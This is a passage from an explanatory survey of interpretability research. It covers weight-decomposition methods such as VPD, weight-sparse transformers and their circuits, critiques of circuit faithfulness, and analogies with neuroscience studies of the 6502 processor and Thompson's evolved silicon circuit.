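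Removals chosen by the adversary do more damage, which Bushnaq and colleagues measured as KL divergence. This is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps, when the predictions bore no relation to the original model's. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal.

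VPD's advantage over transcoders, the substitute networks behind attribution graphs, depends on how the transcoders are trained. In the main comparison, VPD damaged the model less for the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train on the output of a single layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

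Those transcoders were fragile, however. Some had been trained with the original model's activations as input to every layer. When they instead received the slightly wrong outputs of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. Others had been trained on these slightly wrong inputs and failed when given the correct ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for particular errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 in all these conditions, as one would hope, since its components are made of the model's own weights.

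VPD also seems to avoid most of the feature splitting that makes a transcoder's components depend on the size of its dictionary. In runs that allowed half, one, two and four times the usual number of components, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the units they had, however many that was. VPD avoids splitting because invented specialized components interfere with each other when both are left on, so they fail the same test as the "cats" and "dogs" copies.

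### Pieces that span attention heads

Attribution graphs don't explain why an attention head draws on one token and not another. VPD can address this because it splits attention weights in the same way as any others. A head decides how much to draw from an earlier token by computing a "query" from the current token and a "key" from the earlier one, then taking their dot product. Both come from weight matrices, so after VPD the result is a sum over pairs of pieces. For a current token with activations x and an earlier one with activations y, each pair contributes

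(V_query · x) × (U_query · U_key) × (V_key · y).

The pair contributes a lot if the current token contains what the query piece reads, the earlier token contains what the key piece reads, and the two pieces write in matching directions. In this model, how well the directions match also depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention there, and several others do the same to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a single pair of pieces that is active on nearly every token and has its strongest effect at short distances. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown the behaviour. Removing any other query piece in the layer made no visible difference. Treating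 each head as a separate module would therefore have meant describing the same mechanism several times.

Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query piece responds to certain verbs and the key piece to the word "it". The detector often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would do better. This flaw is reassuring about the method, since nobody would have written it into an explanation on purpose.

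### How the model predicts "her"

Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that keeps this prediction likely while an adversary removes other pieces, and ended up with 150.

They followed the two strongest paths to the output. On the first, pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". On the second, pieces in the third layer respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. When they removed one of the first path's attention pieces from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his".

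They then repeated the search without the adversary and got only six pieces, nearly all on the same two paths. With these six alone, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they don't include whatever holds back competing predictions in the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on circuits has the same problem, because most of it tests a circuit with everything else switched off in one particular way.

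The same search for "The prince lost" found six pieces that predict "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six, the model again predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless the input gives specific evidence for another.

The 150-piece explanation is more robust but far from finished. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand most of it, and an adversary can still lower the probability to 0.443. The graph also shows only how strongly one piece influenced another on this sentence, and can't be used to compute the output without the model. Part of the difficulty is that VPD splits the matrices but leaves the neurons between them whole. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the combined output of many pieces, so the effect of one piece can depend on which others are present. Early measurements suggest that most pieces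 interact with few others in this way, but Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure crude.

### Editing by hand

In the same four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one piece and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the model output the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

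Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but larger ones on other text. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model happened to have pieces devoted to them. The experiment shows that knowing what a piece does can be enough to change the model in a predictable way. It gives no reason to prefer hand editing to ordinary training when there are plenty of examples.

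Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report a more striking edit in a larger, 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorized both. They found pieces specific to each phrase. Removing the pieces for either phrase erased its completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged. Then they swapped the write directions between matching pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They had chosen in advance which two pairs of pieces to swap, and they tried no others. The training doesn't reward pieces for working after a swap, so this result is better evidence than a good reconstruction score. It's still an easy case, as they acknowledge, because each phrase is short and has one fixed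 ending.

### Why robustness lets explanations combine

The main reason to insist on an adversary is that people want to understand the model's behavior on more than one text at a time. Suppose one set of pieces, S₁, explains the model's output on one text, and another set, S₂, explains its output on a second. A single account of both would combine the two sets, but the combination may fail on one or both texts.

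Under VPD's requirements, the combined set should preserve the model's output on both texts. For the first text, the combined set is S₁ plus some pieces that the text doesn't need. If the model can do without any combination of those pieces, it can also keep any combination of them without changing its output. The same reasoning applies to the second text. Researchers could then merge explanations of single sentences into an account of pronouns or brackets, and merge such accounts into larger ones.

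Bushnaq and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an extreme version of the "cats" and "dogs" trick. Someone invents a separate piece for every text in the training data, each giving exactly the right output on its own text, and then adds one more piece to make the total match the original weights. Each text has a perfect explanation with a single piece, but together the explanations are a lookup table. They contain no information about how the model works, and combining any two produces nonsense.

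This argument is sound for a perfect decomposition, but the actual one falls well short of that. A 320-step search can find combinations that destroy the model's predictions, though it is unclear whether anyone would want to make those combinations.

Demanding complete robustness would also be a mistake. In a network that uses superposition, circuits that are idle on a given text still add a little interference to the output. These contributions normally cancel, but an adversary free to remove any idle circuits could remove all those that push the output one way and keep the rest. A decomposition that most people would call correct could then fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find general flaws instead of exploiting the interference in one text. They say they have no fully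 satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which combinations of removals people would realistically use.

### Cheaper and larger decompositions

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Three papers from 2026 try to decompose larger models or reduce the compute needed, but each drops a requirement of VPD.

Vigouroux and Sharkey find only the pieces that a model needs for a set of texts chosen by the researcher, instead of decomposing the whole model. Everything else in each matrix goes into a single catch-all piece. This piece stays on for ordinary text, and an adversary attacks it on the chosen texts. Training has to include ordinary text because, when they trained on the two Python phrases alone, the pieces reproduced the completions but removing them damaged the model's predictions on other text.

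They used the four-layer model to test the method on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made of only these pieces behaves much like the original on CSS but fails on everything else. Given English text, it tends to output "the". This may be the most practical form of the idea for an engineer with a specific question, and it resembles Yona's advice not to reconstruct a whole program. Because models sometimes have several mechanisms for the same job, one risk is that the method finds one that suffices and leaves the others in the catch-all.

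In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of a matrix to one feature in the activations. The same number indicates whether the feature is present and whether the piece is switched on. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final predictions, so that the training signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

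To check whether the pieces had recognizable meanings, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For pieces of Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is what guessing would achieve. Their method also did clearly better on Qwen-3-8B. But they dropped the requirement that the model still work when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, because including it had mixed or negative effects on their results. So although their pieces are easier to name, the argument for combining explanations no longer applies to them.

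*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model used so far. The method approximates the matrix W as a product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero. This is again a sum of rank-one pieces, but each piece reads from only a few of the matrix's inputs and writes to only a few of its outputs. A conventional algorithm finds A and B from a small sample of activations, without a network to predict importance scores. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits had fewer connections. In the small model GPT-2, it could replace all 48 attention and neuron matrices at once after some further training.

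Yan and colleagues wanted to compare circuits from the different methods. For a fair comparison, each replaced matrix had to leave the model about equally accurate before they removed anything. Standard VPD never reached that accuracy, so they had to use a variant that trains on the matrix's output, the same change that Cao and colleagues found to improve VPD.

Two outside groups had trouble with VPD on single matrices of larger models, which is a bad sign, though VPD needs careful tuning and its inventors might have done better. They train on final predictions because a matrix's output includes interference that the model doesn't use, and a method that reproduces the whole output may create pieces for noise. But so far the version with the best argument behind it has worked on a small model, and the versions that work on larger models relax the requirements that argument depends on. Sparse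 Weight Decomposition, for instance, doesn't require the model to need only a few pieces on each input. Its pieces have few connections, which makes a circuit diagram smaller but doesn't guarantee that each piece has one job. Cao and colleagues consider the method limited in interpretability.

### Are there true mechanisms to find?

Researchers can check a decomposition of a toy network against the known answer, but there is no known answer for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one first has to accept that a large network has true mechanisms at all.

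Whether the 2-by-2 matrix has parts depends on what the network uses it for as well as on its weights. It split naturally into two pieces because its inputs came in only two kinds. If the inputs had pointed in every direction, nearly all of them would have needed both pieces, and many other splits would have been equally good.

One way to test whether a method finds true mechanisms is to run it twice from different random starting points. Two teams that extract a netlist from the same chip should get the same transistors, and any difference is an error. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's read and write directions across runs on a scale where 1 means identical and an untrained decomposition scores 0.13. The read directions scored 0.52 and the write directions 0.48, so the runs clearly had something in common but did not find the same set of components. Transcoders with their usual training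 were more consistent, scoring 0.61 for the cross-layer type and 0.81 for the single-layer type.

Vigouroux and Sharkey got closer agreement on their two Python phrases, especially in the read directions. They decomposed each phrase separately and then both together, and 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. Narrow, memorized facts may have an identifiable place in the weights even if the rest of the model can be divided in several ways.

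Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that consistency is the right goal. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, which is partly why networks are easy to train, and there may likewise be many equally good decompositions. If so, a researcher can still use any of them to predict what an edit will do. But two researchers could give different, equally accurate lists of a model's parts, and a statement such as "this model has a component for deception" might be true of only one list.

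## The view that readable networks have to be trained that way

Neurons, features and pieces of the weights are all ways to describe a network that nobody trained to be readable. Chip designers give each part few connections because wires take up space, and this happens to make chips easier to read. Ordinary training puts no similar limit on a network's connections, which are its nonzero weights. Some researchers therefore want to change how networks are trained instead of looking for a better way to describe them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs with this aim, which build the explanation into the computation.

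One early attempt, described by Barez and colleagues, constrained only the neurons. It used an activation function called SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that a few strong ones suppress the others. With SoLU, more neurons had a single meaning. But the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify those features again. This suggests that a constraint has to cover the whole network, or features will get mixed together in another part of it instead.

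### Training with one weight in a thousand

The main attempt at such a constraint comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The network started with all its weights, and the share kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough to be kept.

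Scarce weights should discourage superposition, because a neuron needs only one weight to read a concept stored in one number of the residual stream, but ten if the concept is spread over ten numbers. Leo Gao, who led the project, describes another advantage in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. A sparse autoencoder makes each feature active only occasionally, but a feature can still be connected to most of the others. Setting weights to zero removes connections, including interference weights.

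One table in the model stays dense, and it lists how likely each token is to follow any other. Gao and colleagues allow it because it is easy to understand and because the sparse weights then don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Finding the smallest circuit

The nodes and edges in this work are about as small as they could be. A node is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one number and writes one number therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

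To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, a procedure called mean ablation. They then run a second round of training that adjusts only the switches, penalizing errors on the task and each node left on. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token. They look for the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measure a circuit's size by counting its edges.

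### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this model's vocabulary, an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form one token, either (" or ('. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how the signal travels from that token to the output.

In the token's starting residual stream, one number (D) marks a double quote and another (S) marks a single quote. Two neurons in the first layer combine D and S. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it tells the two kinds apart. With idealized values, this step looks like a truth table.

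| Token | D | S | Detector (D + S) | Classifier (D − S) | Closing mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Double |
| (' | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Single |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key. The query from the last token is always positive, so the head draws mainly on the token with the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value makes the model predict a closing double quote, and a negative value a single one.

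The detector works as an OR gate. The classifier is less like a gate, because it uses a number that is positive for one case, negative for another, and zero for a third. But a person can still trace every step of this circuit from input to output, as an engineer can with an adder.

The circuit still performs the task almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its average. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit badly damages performance. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the query is constant. Replacing it with a fixed number on all the training text did about 18% as much damage as removing it, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect approximation.

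The two neurons and the two numbers used inside the attention head have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges to follow, someone might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance, which would be closer to reading a chip's netlist than most interpretability work comes.

### Counting brackets and failing on long lists

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit begins with a signal that is on at every opening bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and if the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

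Taking an average is a strange way to count, and it should fail in predictable ways. The example below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

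Gao and colleagues found both failures. The full model predicts too few brackets on long nested lists, and its errors vary with the size of the depth signal. A misleading comment can make it predict too many on a flat list. Dense models of similar ability, which were not trained to be readable, also fail on long lists. This is the best evidence in the paper because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those the team used to find it.

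A chip would avoid this mistake because a register that holds a count of 2 still holds 2 however long the program runs. Gao and colleagues tested how close their networks come to such clean signals by forcing each node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This often worked, though the results were noisy. Some nodes needed more than two values, including one in the bracket circuit that had separate values for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. At the same total size, nodes were generally easier to reduce to two values in models with *more* nonzero weights, whereas circuits were smaller in models with fewer. Cutting connections therefore gives networks one of the properties that make chips readable, but not automatically the others.

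The bracket circuit is also harder to find than the quote circuit. Its main parts have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, works somewhat like a memory lookup. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain this circuit. They had picked all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work.

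### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Zeroing more weights shrinks the circuits further but makes the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues eased this trade-off by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The larger model predicted code better and was easier to read, since it had more ways to arrange the same number of connections. More training data also improved the model's predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.

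Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because of the hardware. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. A sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros, so they don't form solid blocks. A custom chip wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would need wiring to carry each weight separately from memory to the circuit that uses it, and chips have little space for wires, a limit that also helps make them readable.

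Gao and colleagues expect that nobody will train a leading model this way. They could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge a year later. GPT-3 has thousands of times as many parameters. More efficient training might close part of that gap, but it would not help if more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a possibility Gao and colleagues also raise.

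### Whether the circuits belong to the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that should not exist, because it was for a task the model had never learned: continuing a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. This circuit was harder to find than the one for the real task of choosing "he" or "she", which took about 10 nodes.

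Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If one name is male and the other female, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model is also right 81% of the time when both names have the same gender, so it must mostly match the first. Many of the circuits that Drori found were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

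These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori points out. Drori also froze unwanted nodes at zero instead of at their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing between two pronouns would have had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is better supported than most, since the failures predicted from it occurred in the full model.

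Researchers can also test sparse models by studying individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied, which should restore most of the lost performance, and then only where it did not, which should restore little. The rule also had to work on new text.

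| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones, so the weights give a more detailed account than the label "detects numbers". The gap between sparse and dense models is large, though part of it may arise because a dense model's computation is spread over many more weights, whose smaller effects are harder to describe. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of those weights may have a simple role that the method could not express. A rule also describes when a weight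 matters without explaining what it computes.

### Bridges to an existing model

If leading models will always be dense, sparse models are mainly useful for what they reveal about dense ones. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to train a sparse model as a readable counterpart of a particular dense model. They connected the two with bridges, learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They put a bridge before every attention layer and every layer of neurons.

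The bridges and the sparse model are trained together. Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also runs inputs through the first part of one model, across a bridge and through the rest of the other, and penalizes any difference between the final prediction and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense one step by step as well as in its output.

To test the result, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found the number that distinguishes single from double quotes and worked out how it would change if the quote were single. They then translated that change across the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second test concerned whether a line of code should end with a colon, as after "while True", or without one, as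 after "return True". The edit again shifted the dense model's prediction in the right direction, but less strongly.

So the sparse model can help locate something that the dense model uses, but this doesn't establish that the dense model computes it in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy network that computes logical functions in known steps. A transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced its chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A bridged model has less freedom to take such shortcuts because it must agree with the original before every layer, but within a layer it could still reach the same result by a different calculation.

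The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models without any bridge, which is some independent evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Largely the same tokens are also hard for both kinds of model to predict. But a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason, and two tests on four-layer models are too few to settle whether a readable sparse model explains the dense model it stands in for. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, where a sparse model would have less to imitate.

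### Cheaper constraints

Gao calls training networks to be readable a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits come out so clean. He does not argue that it is necessary. Some results on ordinary models also weaken the case that it is. Arora and colleagues found sparse circuits among the neurons of models not trained to be readable, and Yan and colleagues get sparse connections by factorizing a model's weights after training.

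A constraint can also come after ordinary training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds gates that pass or block information between each pair of tokens in every attention head. Further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the loss near a fixed target. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. This method takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, but it simplifies only which tokens exchange information. The weights stay dense, so a reader still can't trace what a layer does with that information.

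Other designs replace parts of the transformer. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) swaps attention for a set of learned channels, some of which come to stand for concepts such as "woman". Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight, so people can plot the curve and sometimes recognize a formula. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has convincingly shown that these networks work at the size of a large language model.

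The largest of these efforts constrains the model near its output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its results through a layer of concepts just before it chooses a word. Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the library doesn't cover. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters, and the loss in performance it caused did not grow with scale. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

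That is much less than 100 to 1,000 times the computation, but it provides a different kind of readability. Someone can see which concepts led Steerling-8B to a word and can strengthen or weaken a concept's influence. The layers that determine which concepts apply are still an ordinary dense transformer. A chip with this kind of readability would have a label on every output pin but no diagram of the circuits behind them.

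## The view that a full parts list does not give understanding

Some critics think someone could have a complete and accurate list of a system's parts and connections and still not understand how it works. They doubt that finding a neural network's parts is the key to understanding it. Researchers who study neurons, features, pieces of the weights or sparse networks mostly assume that it is, though they disagree about what the parts are.

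The biologist Yuri Lazebnik raised this worry in a 2002 essay titled *Can a biologist fix a radio?* He imagined biologists studying radios the way they study cells. As Jonas and Kording retell it, the biologists would obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and record which damaged component went with which fault. They would end up with a list of the parts a radio needs, but no account of how it turns a signal into sound. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could fix a broken radio.

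### Neuroscience methods on a processor

Jonas and Kording wanted to try the same idea on a system that was closer in complexity to a brain but that people already understood. They chose the 6502 processor, for which the Visual6502 team had produced a netlist and a simulation. They ran ten seconds each of three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no controls. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which they analysed as if it had come from a brain.

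Neuroscientists learn a lot from lesions, which are damaged areas of the brain. Jonas and Kording imitated lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the netlist.)

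The 186 transistors that stopped only one game when disabled carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any program can use. The chip therefore has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, although the result could suggest that it does.

An adder shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose that forcing one transistor on makes the carry out of the lowest column always 0.

| Sum | In binary | Correct result | Result with the fault |
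|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 0010 + 0001 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 + 2 | 0100 + 0010 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 + 1 | 0011 + 0001 | 4 | 2 |

The fault matters only when both numbers are odd. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds two odd numbers before its first frame, only Donkey Kong will fail. With other games, or a longer test, a different set of transistors would have looked specific to one game.

The other methods also found patterns that resembled those in real brains, but explained just as little. For example, Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, which neuroscientists would call tuning. But none of the five they present was directly involved in setting the brightness. They think the apparent tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the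 game.

In another analysis, of 64 of the processor's transistors, most pairs showed little or no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But a model that assumed independence was very bad at predicting how many would switch on at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the processor it came from simple switches.

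When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, they found rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They then tested which regions influenced which by checking whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

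In their most successful analysis, Jonas and Kording summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as combinations of six patterns, then compared these with 25 signals whose purposes they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but identifying them doesn't explain how the processor adds.

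### What carries over to networks

Jonas and Kording could measure everything and repeat any experiment. Interpretability researchers often cite these same abilities as advantages over neuroscientists, but having them does not answer the objection that a full parts list does not give understanding.

Still, their results don't show that the netlist lacked the necessary information. Engineers can work out the 6502's adder from the same netlist because they know what an adder looks like and what the processor's instructions are supposed to do. The experiment therefore counts against a set of methods applied without that knowledge. Jonas and Kording similarly think that neuroscientists could understand a processor, but not with their current approaches, and that knowing about adders in advance would have made it possible to search for one. This conclusion is less reassuring for neural networks,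 because nobody has a list of what to search for in them.

Most of the methods they tried have close relatives in interpretability.

| On the processor | On a network | Advantage of the network version |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one transistor on | Ablation | Researchers can measure small changes in the predictions on many texts |
| Tuning to brightness | Labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it | Researchers can write new texts to test the label |
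| Six patterns of activity | Sparse autoencoder | It can find millions of features |
| Predicting one region from another | Attribution graph | The edges come from the weights of a substitute model, and not only from correlations |

The tuning result is probably the most useful warning. A label such as "Colorado" might predict a neuron's activations as well as brightness predicted the activity of some transistors, without explaining the neuron's function. Researchers can guard against this by checking how the neuron affects the output, as Shone and Dunlap did with the neuron that promotes the word "John".

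The lesion result is easier to answer. Removing a part shows only that something depends on it. Researchers learn much more if they give the part a different value and correctly predict the new output, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas features with California ones. Jonas and Kording did not try anything comparable on the chip, such as changing one digit at the adder's input and predicting the new sum.

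Jonas and Kording suggest a good way to improve their experiment, which is to isolate one behaviour. A game is a poor probe because it uses so many of the processor's functions at once. If the processor did the same arithmetic operation at every step, a lesion would be much more informative. They consider this kind of isolation extremely difficult or impossible in a brain, but interpretability researchers do it all the time. For example, "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" differ in a single word, so any difference in the predicted pronoun must come from that word.

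Isolating a behaviour does not guarantee a correct explanation, though. An engineer who studied a processor only as it computed 2 + 1 could conclude that the carry circuit was useless, because that sum never needs the carry from the lowest column. A method can also find something that isn't there, as when Drori applied the pruning method to a task that a model had never learned and it still found a circuit.

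Jonas and Kording mention a more demanding standard of understanding, which is to describe a part so accurately that a synthetic replacement would work in its place. The hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 came close to meeting this standard for one family of neurons. Researchers have nothing comparable for most of what networks do.

### A circuit that nobody designed

People designed the 6502, so researchers could check the neuroscience methods against a known design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit with no designer's plan to recover.

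Adrian Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a chip made of small cells, with settings stored in memory that determine which logic gate each cell acts as and how it connects to its neighbours. He let an evolutionary algorithm choose the 1,800 bits of settings for a 10-by-10 corner of the chip.

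The algorithm started with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. It then mutated and recombined the settings, favoring those that scored well, to make the next generation. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. This was surprising because the circuit had no clock to time the tones. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

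Thompson first traced the wiring to see which parts mattered, and left out everything with no path to the output. About half of the cells and wires remained. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could fix at constant values without making the circuit worse. This left 32 of the 100 cells.

Some of those 32 cells should not have mattered either, because no path led from them to the circuit's output. Holding one in the top-left corner constant caused only a slight delay or a few unwanted pulses. Holding one at the bottom right constant severely damaged performance, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

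Later analysis explained part of how the circuit works. While the input is high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit are broken, the loop that produces the output holds a constant value, and all visible activity stops within a few tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. The circuit therefore keeps track of time without any visible activity. Neither a simulation of its gates nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior. One guess is that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

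The same analysis did show how the rest of the circuit turns this faint trace into a steady output. The process depends on precise delays in certain signals. The cells with no path to the output all lie on or beside those signals' route, so they probably fine-tune the delays. The analysis also established that the circuit settles into a stable, predictable state during every input cycle, which makes it very unlikely to malfunction after running for a long time. An engineer who wanted to use the circuit would care a great deal about this stability, and could know about it without understanding how the timing works.

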